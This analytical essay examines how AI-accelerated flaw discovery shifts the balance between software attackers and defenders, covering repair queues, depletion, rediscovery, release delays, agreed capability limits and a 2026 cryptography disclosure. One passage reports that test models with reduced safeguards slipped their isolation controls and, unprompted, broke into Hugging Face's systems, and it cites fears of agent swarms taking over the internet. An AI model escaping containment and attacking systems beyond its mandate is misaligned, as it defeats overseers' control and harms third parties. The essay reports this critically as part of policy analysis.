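Slow defenders with no head start nearly always lose to fast attackers. A year's head start makes the attackers' speed nearly irrelevant, because defenders fix most of the flaws before attackers begin. Halving the average repair time reduces the share of flaws left at the end of the head start by exactly as much as doubling the head start does.

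Even if defenders are likely to repair each flaw before attackers exploit it, an organisation with many flaws can still be exposed. If the hospital's software has 20 such flaws and the races are independent, a 12-month head start gives defenders only about a 25 percent chance of winning all 20. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* describes a similar, older argument by Anderson that many hard-to-find flaws favour the attacker, who needs only one. The argument is weaker when barriers force an attacker to combine several flaws.

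The formula also assumes that attackers have no comparable tool during the head start and that the two sides search independently. It assumes that defenders close the flaw everywhere at once, although the hospital would update its printers in batches, and that their patch gives attackers no clues, although a real patch can.

The assumption of a constant repair rate is also doubtful. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,400 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found many more very long repair times than a constant rate would produce. Suppose 90 percent of flaws take one month to close on average, while the other 10 percent, perhaps in printers whose maker has gone out of business, take 51 months. The overall average is still six months, and a 12-month head start still gives the defenders about a 93 percent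 chance. But a second year raises that only to 94 percent, compared with 99 percent if all flaws were equally easy to close, because more time does little for systems that nobody can repair.

### Limited repair capacity

The formula also assumes that work on one flaw never delays work on another, as if each had its own repair team. Suppose instead that important software contains 10,000 flaws and that people can close 500 a month. Clearing them would take 20 months, no matter how fast AI finds them. In a six-month head start, people would close 3,000, whereas the single-flaw formula would predict about 6,300.

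| Flaws closed per month | New flaws per month | Flaws left after six months | Months to clear them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 7,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 10 |
| 500 | 200 | 8,200 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5,200 | 12.5 |
| 500 | 500 | 10,000 | Never |

These numbers are illustrative too. If no new flaws arrive, doubling the repair capacity halves the time needed to clear the backlog. If 200 arrive each month, doubling it cuts the time by more than half, from 33 months to 12.5, because new flaws use up 200 repairs a month in both cases and only the remaining capacity reduces the backlog. If new flaws arrive as fast as people close them, no head start is long enough to clear the backlog.

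The order of repairs matters as much as their number. Suppose attackers would actually use 500 of the 10,000 flaws. If maintainers could identify those 500, they could fix them all in the first month. If they worked in random order, they would fix only about 150 of them in six months.

Some evidence suggests that real repair work behaves like a queue served by a limited staff. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) uses only the dates of reports and fixes to estimate how many people were making repairs and how much they got done. It reports 91 to 96 percent accuracy on data from open-source projects and a logistics company.

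*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) also models undiscovered flaws. New code adds to the stock of these flaws, while discovery, redesign and the removal of old systems reduce it. Genuine findings join a repair queue, which grows when they arrive faster than staff can handle them. In this model, better AI causes a temporary surge in findings as it works through the old stock, followed by a steady flow that depends on how many flaws programmers add. Overload also makes triage worse, so dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones.

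Faghani simulated networks of 260 connected systems and compared remedies when AI found flaws eight times as fast as before. In a network with a few heavily connected hubs, doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66, where lower is better. Weakening the connections between systems by 60 percent gave 0.83, and doing both gave 0.62. Faghani writes in the paper's summary that separating systems can work better than faster repair in such networks, but faster repair worked better in this simulation. Faghani chose the simulation's inputs rather than measuring them, so another network could give a different ranking.

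### When both sides invest more

AI can give one side an advantage even if it improves both sides' searches equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed why in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, which models a program with *N* flaws, of which attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*. A flaw is useful to attackers only if defenders have missed it. The expected number of useful flaws is therefore A × (N − D)/N, the number attackers find times the share defenders miss.

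Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 1,000. The defenders have missed 90 percent of the flaws, so the attackers can use about 900 of the ones they found. If each side finds 5,000, the attackers can use about 2,500. If each side finds 9,000, the number falls back to about 900, and if both find all 10,000, it falls to zero.

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort gives attackers more to use. Later the defenders have covered so much of the program that attackers find few flaws that the defenders have missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of armies at a border. A small defending force leaves gaps that an invader can exploit, but a large enough one can cover the whole border.

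The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that programmers add no new flaws during the contest, and that the number each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed these assumptions in an appendix and concluded that reasonable changes leave the basic pattern intact. The model also has only one round, so it can't represent a head start.

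A bigger problem with applying the model to the present surge is that it counts a flaw as harmless once defenders find it, even if they have not repaired it. More discovery favours defence only if repair keeps up. In the example where each side finds 9,000 flaws, if the defenders have had time to repair only 3,000, the attackers can use about 6,300 of their finds, not 900.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that are slow to adopt new security technology, points out that the result also depends on companies spending money on defence. If a hospital does nothing, *D* is zero for the software it runs itself, and every improvement in AI helps attackers.

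Nobody knows how many flaws the world's software contains, so nobody can tell how far along this curve the two sides are. They may also be at different points for different programs. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that "balance" can refer to cost, damage or difficulty, and suggests that how to move the balance toward defence matters more than which side is ahead.

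### Faster searches, more inventive searches and slow installation

Other models compare kinds of AI progress by how much they would help defenders. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes tools that search faster from tools that keep finding new places to search.

Both people and fuzzers find new flaws more slowly as a search goes on. A technical companion with nearly the same title, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), describes the rate as C × t^(−α), where *C* is the initial speed, *t* is the time spent searching, and *α* measures how quickly the rate falls. The searcher eventually finds almost everything it can if *α* is above 1, but the total keeps growing for as long as the search continues if *α* is below 1.

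Lohn and Jackson used an *α* of 3 for a simple fuzzer. With their other settings, the fuzzer would find about 43 bugs in FFmpeg, no matter how long it ran. For a group of bug bounty hunters, *α* was about 0.4, and the same equation gives just over 100 bugs in the first year and more than 400 in ten years. The real total must be finite, but the hunters showed no sign of reaching it.

Lohn and Jackson concluded that a faster tool with a fixed range helps defenders, who can use it to remove every flaw it can find before they release a program. A more inventive tool could do more harm than good because it would keep finding flaws in software already in use.

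Recent AI seems to be faster and more inventive. Mythos Preview, for example, found many more flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had fixed the ones an earlier model found. But Lohn and Jackson's warning is a stronger argument against developing such a tool than against using an existing one. Once attackers can get an equally inventive tool, defenders can't keep the flaws hidden by refusing to search.

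Their other model starts when somebody discloses a flaw. It estimates how many computers are exposed at each moment by combining the time needed to write a patch, the time to install it and the time to write an exploit. The data predate the current AI surge. About 80 percent of flaws had a patch by the day of disclosure, half had an exploit within 50 days, and only about half of machines had the typical patch after 100 days.

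Lohn and Jackson then sped up one stage of patching at a time for flaws that had no patch at disclosure. Writing patches instantly reduced the peak share of exposed computers by only about 13 percent, while installing them five times as fast reduced it by about 25 percent. After 100 days, instant patch writing had cut exposure by about 20 percent, while faster installation had cut it by what their report gives as "400 percent", which presumably means to about a fifth of what it would otherwise have been.

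If AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly, 30 percent more computers would be exposed on day 100 than without AI. Attackers could use their exploits immediately, but defenders would still have to install their patches. This result depends on installation staying slow, and it does not hold for a browser that updates itself within hours.

The model treats the stages as independent, although a patch can help attackers write an exploit. It also assumes that attackers can spread a finished exploit without delay, which is too pessimistic for flaws such as the one in Java, where each application needs its own exploit. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but they imply that people who run many machines gain more from faster installation than from faster patch writing, which is consistent with what happened in 2026.

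### Equal improvements and more attacks

Two papers published in 2026 conclude that AI could increase successful attacks even if it helps attackers and defenders equally. Both use queueing models, in which flaws arrive, wait for repair and leave the queue.

In the model by Yun and colleagues, a flaw leaves the queue when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it. Patching capacity is fixed, while the rate of attacks grows with the number of open flaws. The researchers model AI's effect by multiplying some of the rates by four.

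| Who has AI | Flaws arriving per unit of time | Successful exploits per unit of time | Share of flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 2.06 | 41% |
| Both sides | 20 | 8.24 | 41% |
| Attackers only | 20 | 13.23 | 66% |

When both sides have AI, the number of open flaws stays the same, but successful attacks happen four times as often. The last column, which follows from the other two, shows why. In this model, AI makes flaws arrive four times as fast, and attackers win the same share of the races as before. If AI mainly speeds up the discovery of a fixed stock of old flaws, the same attacks would happen in a quarter of the time and then stop. The increase would last only if programmers also added flaws four times as fast. It is more worrying if only attackers have AI, because they then win a larger share of the races.

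Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (*Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, 2026) keep the rate at which flaws arrive constant, so their result has a different cause. They assume that several attackers can use the same flaw and that each attacker attracts others, for instance by sharing an exploit. To show how fast this can happen, they cite a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, took control of its first victim in under four hours and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

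If neither side has a head start and defenders and attackers search at constant rates d and a, defenders find a flaw first with probability d/(d+a), as in the formula for Parrot. But defenders must then repair the flaws one at a time, in the order they found them, while the number of attackers grows. Cosandal and colleagues show that the average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the rate at which they work through the repair queue.

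In one example, the number of attackers initially grows at a rate of 0.15. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and have a spare repair rate of 0.20 after handling new flaws. Attackers exploit the average flaw 34 times. When AI doubles both sides' abilities, discovery rises to 0.50 and spare repair capacity to 1.20. But the attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55, which is faster than discovery, so the average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite.

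The average number of attacks can be infinite without every flaw attracting endless attacks, because rare flaws stay hidden from defenders for a very long time while the number of attackers keeps doubling. In reality, attackers would run out of victims. Cosandal and colleagues also describe a version of the model in which attackers gradually lose interest, which keeps the average finite.

The result also depends on what "doubling" includes. In the example, AI doubles the rate at which attackers attract others but not the rate at which they carry out an exploit and leave. The attackers' growth rate is the difference between the two, so it more than triples. If AI also doubled the second rate, the growth rate would be only 0.30, and the researchers' formula would give an average of about 6.6 exploits per flaw, well below the original 34. The example therefore proves that equal improvement can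 hurt defenders, but not that it usually does.

In this model, defenders with a fixed budget do best if they first pay for enough repair capacity to handle new flaws and then split the rest equally between faster discovery and faster repair. This assumes that raising either rate costs the same. AI has made discovery much cheaper than repair, so most maintainers probably need to spend more of their money on repair.

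### Whether old code runs out of flaws

A head start has lasting value only if repairs noticeably reduce the number of flaws attackers can find, an effect called depletion. If a program has so many flaws that fixing hundreds makes no difference, attackers can find others.

More than two decades ago, Rescorla questioned whether finding flaws reduces the number left. His data couldn't rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given program at the same rate for years. If the number left doesn't fall, he argued, there is no reason to believe that publishing flaws reduces the total cost of attacks, because publication tells attackers about flaws they might never have found.

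He compared the expected damage from publishing a flaw with that from keeping it secret. If a researcher publishes the flaw along with its fix, attackers will use it against people who haven't updated. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may be no attacks, but an attacker may also rediscover the flaw and use it secretly until somebody notices, after which the public attacks happen anyway. If the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, publishing reduces the expected damage only when the chance of rediscovery is above 80 percent.

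Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order, and he counted only immediate costs. His calculation also changes when updates are faster, because a flaw does less damage after publication if most users install the fix within a day.

Later studies found some depletion in the supply of flaws. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* followed 15 versions of the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years. About 61 percent of the code in the last version predated the study and had never changed, and 62 percent of the reported flaws were equally old. The study found strong statistical evidence that reports of flaws decreased. However, the decline was slower and began later than an earlier analysis had suggested, according to a note Ozment added to that analysis in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*.

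*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became less vulnerable over time.

A fall in reports can also mean that fewer people are looking for flaws. Neuhaus and Plattner found in *Software Security Economics* (2012) that the number of people contributing security fixes to Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A project that loses half its security developers might therefore appear to be running out of flaws.

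The depletion of flaws also depends on the search method. While vulnerability reports for OpenBSD were declining, the code already contained the flaw that Mythos Preview found after 27 years. People had partly exhausted the flaws they could find with the methods of the time, but a new method found others. Defenders therefore need to exhaust only the flaws that attackers' tools can find.

Dontje's October 2026 forecast that the surge will level off is based on earlier surges. When researchers learn to recognise a new type of bug, reports jump, then decline as developers fix the existing examples.

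The comparison is reasonable for one model, but each better model may have the same effect as discovering another type of bug. For example, radare2 received 372 reports after its maintainer had fixed everything an earlier tool found. Fixes are reportedly outpacing reports in one part of the Linux kernel, which is a better sign if true.

The most dangerous flaws might run out sooner than the rest. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that severe flaws tend to be superficial and that Mythos Preview benefited from picking the easy ones. If so, defenders could remove much of the danger early. The post predicts that AI discovery will favour defence in the long run but leave old systems and those who patch slowly acutely vulnerable for a while. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay on Schneier's website, also predicts that AI will remove the obvious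 flaws first, but it treats the number of flaws and AI's ability to find the subtle ones as unknown.

### Whether attackers find the same flaws

Rediscovery, where attackers and defenders find the same flaws, is a separate question from depletion, which concerns how many flaws are left. Before capable AI, the evidence suggested that rediscovery was rare. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe RAND's 2017 study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, as the most sophisticated analysis of the question up to then. They say it supports, though not conclusively, Rescorla's claim that when a defender discovers a flaw, an attacker is unlikely to have found it.

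In a mailing-list exchange in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that researchers hadn't studied rediscovery enough to settle the question.

Similar AI models probably make rediscovery more common, because they learn from much of the same material and search the same code in similar ways. Curl's duplicate reports and the four organisations that found the PHP flaws fit this explanation. In dnsmasq, a small program that many home routers use, OpenAI's Codex Security independently identified the faulty patterns behind four of six flaws that the project later fixed, which also fits. But people are more likely to notice and report coincidences than their absence, so a few such cases can't show how often rediscovery happens.

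Defenders can benefit when they and attackers find more of the same flaws. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws, each side finds 1,000, and the defenders repair all the flaws they find. If the searches are independent, both sides find about 100 of the same flaws, and attackers can still use about 900 of theirs. If similar models lead both sides to 600 of the same flaws, attackers can use only 400. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected this effect to favour defence and thought it might offset attackers' early gains from automation.

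The benefit again depends on repair. If defenders fix only 30 percent of what they find, the attackers in the second case can still use 820 flaws. Attackers with a similar model will probably find the unrepaired flaws in the defenders' queue next. In Rescorla's calculation, more rediscovery strengthens the case for publishing those flaws.

The overlap between two independent searches could in principle show how many flaws remain in a program. If each search finds 1,000 flaws and 100 are common to both, each has found about a tenth of the total, so the program contains about 10,000. If 600 are common to both, the estimate falls to about 1,700. But the true number could still be 10,000 if the searches overlapped because the models tend to find the same flaws. A rise in duplicates may therefore reflect similar tools rather than a shrinking number of undiscovered flaws. A fairer test would compare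 very different methods, such as a language model, a fuzzer and a human team, on the same version of a program.

### Flaws in new code

Even if people repaired all of today's code, new code would bring new flaws. Suppose programmers add 200 flaws a month, and each flaw takes six months on average to find, fix and patch everywhere. About 1,200 flaws will then be open at any time. Doubling either the monthly additions or the average time to close a flaw would double that number.

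AI could raise this number by helping people write more code. Ozment and Schechter counted between 0 and 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines of code added or changed in each new version of OpenBSD, and they expected these figures to rise as people found more flaws. At the upper figure, a million new lines would lead to 33 reported flaws. If AI helped programmers write ten million lines in the same time, the same rate would lead to 330, and the total would stay at 33 only if the new code had a tenth as many flaws per line.

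Shi and colleagues found that OpenBSD and Firefox became more secure over time, but that their newer developers didn't necessarily write more secure code. The data end in 2020, before AI wrote much software. CVE totals can't show whether AI has made new code better or worse, because a CVE entry doesn't normally record whether a person or a model wrote the faulty line.

AI can also check new code before release, as Google's agents do for Chrome. Lohn and Jackson's case for faster discovery is strongest here, because a flaw that developers remove before release never needs a CVE number or a patch on every affected device. Developers of closed-source software can search each new version before outsiders see it, which gives them a small head start even if attackers have the same model. Open-source projects that write their code in public have less of this advantage, because attackers can examine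 each change as soon as a developer posts it.

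## What slower growth in AI capability would change

Each better model lets both attackers and defenders search code more thoroughly, so some people want models to improve more slowly. "Slowdown" can mean at least three things. In a plateau, the best models stop improving. With delayed release, companies keep building better models but release them later or to fewer people. With restricted attack capability, models keep improving in general, but developers limit their ability to attack software.

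A plateau is hypothetical for now. Epoch AI combines many AI tests into one index, and its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the new model added roughly four months' worth of progress. That month AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and it is uncertain. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

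### If the best models stop improving

If every AI company stopped at today's level, AI would still find many flaws for a while, because nobody has yet used the best models on most of the world's software. But the number of flaws AI could find would grow only when programmers wrote new code, and every repair would reduce it. If Parrot's maintainer searched the program repeatedly and fixed everything the best model found, an attacker with the same model would probably find little. The Firefox searches suggest that, at present, this assurance lasts only until the next model comes out.

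Repair capacity would keep growing for some time, because many maintainers and hospitals haven't yet adopted existing tools. But the tools wouldn't get better, and people would still have to check AI-written patches.

A plateau also wouldn't stop attackers from catching up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper computing and more efficient training. More people can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and anyone with a given budget can train a better model than before (the performance effect). Companies with the most computing power therefore tend to reach new abilities first, and they can stay ahead even as older abilities spread.

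Suppose a model that can find Parrot's missing check costs $100 million to train, and the cost halves every year. After five years, a criminal group could train one for about $3 million. If AI capability kept improving, a company spending $100 million would by then have a much better model, and defenders could use it to find flaws that the criminals' model misses. If capability plateaued, the company's model would be no better than the criminals', so defenders' only head start would be the years before criminals could afford to train the first model.

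This assumes that training keeps getting cheaper after the best models stop improving, which is likely if companies agree to limit capability. If progress stopped because researchers ran out of ideas, training costs might fall more slowly. Even then, attackers could use any model of that capability that its developer had released for download.

### If companies release better models later

Companies already delay some releases, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI with Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* went further and announced that new safeguards would guide how fast the company developed its models.

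Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the time gained by delaying a release an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and it ends when that ability is widely available. Defenders can use this time even if they don't have the new model. A hospital that learns attackers will soon be able to find flaws like Parrot's can move its printers to a separate network, back up its records and plan how to work without computers for a week.

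Toner suggests two ways to make the buffer longer. Companies can delay wide release, so that the buffer ends later. Researchers can also get better at predicting dangerous abilities, so that it starts sooner without anyone having to withhold a model.

But Toner thinks it would be a mistake to try to keep a dangerous ability out of attackers' hands forever. A government can monitor the most advanced models of the day by watching a few enormous computing centres. To stop people from using AI to find flaws like Parrot's, it has to control more and more ordinary computers each year, because a task that needed a world-class computing centre can often run on a good gaming chip within a couple of years. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a similar comparison with nuclear weapons. Controls on them have been hugely expensive, and were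 enforceable only because a weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

Delaying a model's release doesn't reduce the number of flaws. The company and its partners can find more of them with each new model while everyone else waits. The longer head start helps only defenders who have the model or whose suppliers do. The volunteer maintainers who most need help with repairs would also have to wait for the better repair tools.

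Delaying release also does not prevent accidents inside the company, a criticism that Lawfare, a website on law and national security, makes of rules that cover only release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports one such accident. During internal tests, OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards when they got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it.

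Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives this incident as one of two reasons to slow AI development itself. The other is that AI has begun to speed up work on its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over enough computers to control the entire internet. If the attacker might be a model that its developer is still testing, defenders have no head start, and only slower development or better containment gives them time.

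### If models improve less at attack

Restricting attack skill would be the best of the three for defenders, if developers could do it, because repair tools would keep improving while attackers gained little. But defenders and attackers need the same skills to find a flaw, and Moonshot's attempt to keep hacking skill out of its model had only a small effect.

Some attack skills are easier to separate from defensive ones. A defender needs to show once, on a test machine, that Parrot leaks memory. A thief also has to make the exploit work on many kinds of printer, avoid notice and turn the stolen data into money. A developer could train a model to refuse those extra tasks but still find the flaw and write the patch.

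More flaws would still become findable under this approach, because a model that understands code better will find more mistakes in it. Defenders would get a head start only if developers gave them a less restricted version of the model, which would require checking who they are. How quickly attackers caught up would depend on the least careful developer of a capable model, since attackers would use that developer's model. They could also retrain a downloadable model to restore the missing skills.

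### Whether repair would catch up

Newer AI models do little to shorten the time that maintainers spend reading reports, hospitals spend waiting for maintenance windows and manufacturers spend retesting medical devices. If better models find flaws faster than these groups can deal with them, slower growth in AI capability gives them a chance to catch up.

Suppose again that AI can find 10,000 flaws in important software and that people close 500 a month. Suppose also that each new generation of models exposes another 3,000 that earlier models missed. If a new generation arrives every six months, people close 3,000 flaws in that time and the new models expose 3,000 more, so the backlog never shrinks. If a new generation arrives once a year, people clear the backlog in 32 months, compared with 20 months if no new generations arrive.

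But new models can also speed up repair. The table shows how many months it takes to clear the backlog if each generation lets people close more flaws per month.

| New generation arrives | No gain in repair | 20% gain each time | 50% gain each time | 100% gain each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 6 months | Never | 30 | 21 | 16 |
| Every 12 months | 32 | 24 | 21 | 19 |
| Never | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

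Slower growth in AI capability clears the backlog sooner if each model generation speeds up repair by 20 percent, but later if each generation doubles the speed of repair. At about 50 percent, slower growth makes little difference. These figures are illustrative and don't account for attackers, who also get better models sooner when growth is fast.

Nobody has measured the real gain from a new generation of AI models. However, the backlog of unpatched reports from Anthropic's open-source scan kept growing through 2026. For open-source software at least, that fits the left side of the table better than the right. A company that can change its own code and update its own servers may be further to the right, in which case it would lose more from a slowdown.

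Slower growth would also help with protection that doesn't depend on repairing each flaw. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. It sorts measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. The police might avoid an attack on the hospital by arresting the gang planning it. The hospital could defend itself by filtering the messages that reach Parrot. If the attack succeeded anyway, staff could remedy the damage by restoring patients' records from backups, without paying a ransom.

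Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, works out a response and puts it into practice. Any of these steps can take longer than the few months between models. A hospital might spend a year budgeting for a separate printer network, and by then attackers' tools may be able to get around it. With slower growth, defenders would finish more of these responses while they were still useful.

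### Whether organisations would use the time

Extra time helps only if people use it. US agencies had years to modernise their most critical old systems and still left most of the work undone.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls to slow AI made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He says the question was always "*what would you do with the extra time*?" Organisations with old software could already have used that time well, by replacing unsupported equipment, listing their devices and rewriting neglected libraries. Few did enough of this, probably because the danger seemed distant. A plateau in AI capability could make it seem distant again, and a hospital manager who reads that AI has stopped improving may spend the money for this work on something else.

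OpenAI said in October that defenders were in a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen systems before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks governments to require companies to secure the systems they control and to help modernise old defences. Requirements with deadlines would do more than a slowdown alone, because organisations would have to act even if their managers felt no urgency. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the idea of a window because it sells the tools defenders would use, but that doesn't make the window less real.

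Toner also accepts that the strategy could fail. The buffer might be too short, or improving security at the companies that run critical infrastructure might be extremely difficult.

### Proposals for agreed limits

In late November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how much smarter than people AI may become. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit. The essay also gives better defence against cyberattacks as a reason to keep building smarter AI.

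Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, in a commentary that shares the essay's title, *People must remain in control of the future*. But even a limit that companies will later raise could be useful to people with a backlog to clear if it holds for a year or two.

The bigger problem for defenders is the condition for raising the limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies wait until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI's behaviour. Researchers could reach such a milestone in three months, while hospitals were still testing their first patches. To make the pause protect old software as well, AI companies could add a second condition, such as a minimum share of power and water companies that have replaced their unsupported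 equipment.

Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan pointed out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and not the second, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as writing code. Kaplan also thought companies could easily game perplexity, and that a limit based on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

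If AI capability were limited by capping perplexity, a company could keep its model at the cap and still train it to find many more software flaws. Defenders would believe that the number of flaws AI could find had stopped growing when it had not. A limit meant to give defenders time should therefore also use direct tests of hacking skill.

Even the perplexity scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers the score for each piece. Comparing the scores directly would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Pachocki proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity, so the companies could probably solve this problem.

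### If growth resumes suddenly

Ending a pause abruptly could undo part of its benefit. Suppose people use a three-year pause to fix every flaw that today's models can find. Then three generations' worth of progress arrives at once and exposes 9,000 more. At 500 repairs a month, fixing them all takes 18 months, and the average flaw stays open for nine months. If the same progress had come in three yearly steps, people would have fixed each batch of 3,000 within six months, and the average flaw would have stayed open for three months.

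Agreed limits make such a jump more likely. Companies could keep buying computers and improving their methods while they waited, and when the limit rose, several could pass the old one in the same month. Nobody would know in advance what the new models could do. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as models enter the next range of perplexity scores, but doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them today.

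The jump could also come from outside the big companies. Toner mentions that someone might invent a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide use much better at hacking. This would be worse for defenders than a powerful new model, because a company can give its partners a new model first, but attackers would already have the old ones on their own computers.

Companies could reduce the danger by raising the limit in small steps and giving defenders each new model before releasing it to the public. Much of the work done during the pause to isolate old equipment and translate risky code into Rust will still protect people from flaws that no model has found yet. If they spend three years fixing individual flaws instead, a better model may find thousands of others.

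### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Defenders recently gained some time in one case. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while they were testing unreleased models. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. A printer might use it to check that an update comes from the manufacturer.

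The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so a program can follow the method perfectly and still be vulnerable. The remedy is to replace the method everywhere it is used. US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which researchers designed to withstand future quantum computers, already provide a replacement. It relies on different mathematics and doesn't have these weaknesses, so nearly all the remaining work is installing it.

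The two companies told the US government first and haven't published their methods or said which types of cryptography are affected. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This combines delayed release with limits on the models' attack skills. The companies have also brought forward their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

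The government's deadlines are much later. In June, before the public knew of the weaknesses, Vought (2026) set the deadlines for civilian agencies in the memorandum *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives the dates for national security systems, which the memorandum doesn't cover.

| Who has to switch | Which systems | Deadline |
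|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own | First half of 2027 |
| US national security agencies | New purchases | From 2027 |
| US civilian agencies | Priority systems, for exchanging secret keys | End of 2030 |
| US civilian agencies | Priority systems, for digital signatures | 2031 |
| US civilian agencies | Everything else | 2035 |
| US national security agencies | Everything | 2035 |

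The agencies' most important systems therefore have about three and a half years longer than the companies have given themselves, and some other systems have eight. The comparison is a little unfair because the two young technology companies have far less old equipment than the US government, and because the government set its dates in response to quantum computers, which Vought's memorandum says may become powerful enough in the coming decade. Under the memorandum's plan, agencies spend 2026 and 2027 mostly listing what they have, and run pilots in 2027 and 2028.

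On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged those responsible for national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately (gHale 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Researchers expect attacks to improve (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

How long secrecy helps depends on how soon somebody else finds the weaknesses. Two companies have already found some separately within a few months, so a third could too. The companies acknowledge that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Other researchers also know from the announcement that there is something to find, though this is a much vaguer hint than those that help attackers find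 a flaw in a program. If another group succeeds within a year, Anthropic and OpenAI should have finished switching, but most civilian agencies would still be running pilots.

*NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now, presumably to read them once they can break the encryption. It is already too late to protect some secrets, because switching to new encryption in 2027 won't protect a message copied in 2025. The NSA also warns that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, so every purchase made during the delay could add to the number of legacy systems. To prevent this, Vought's memorandum asks agencies to make their systems "cryptographically agile", which means that they can change to a new encryption method with little disruption. Agencies also have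 to identify systems that can't support the new methods and prioritize replacing or retiring them.

Slower AI progress might have helped here. If the models had found these weaknesses in 2031 instead of 2026, the government's priority systems would already have switched, assuming agencies met their deadlines. But the discovery also persuaded the two companies to switch years earlier than planned. Without it, they would probably have kept their old schedule, and an adversary who found the weaknesses first would have had no reason to warn them.
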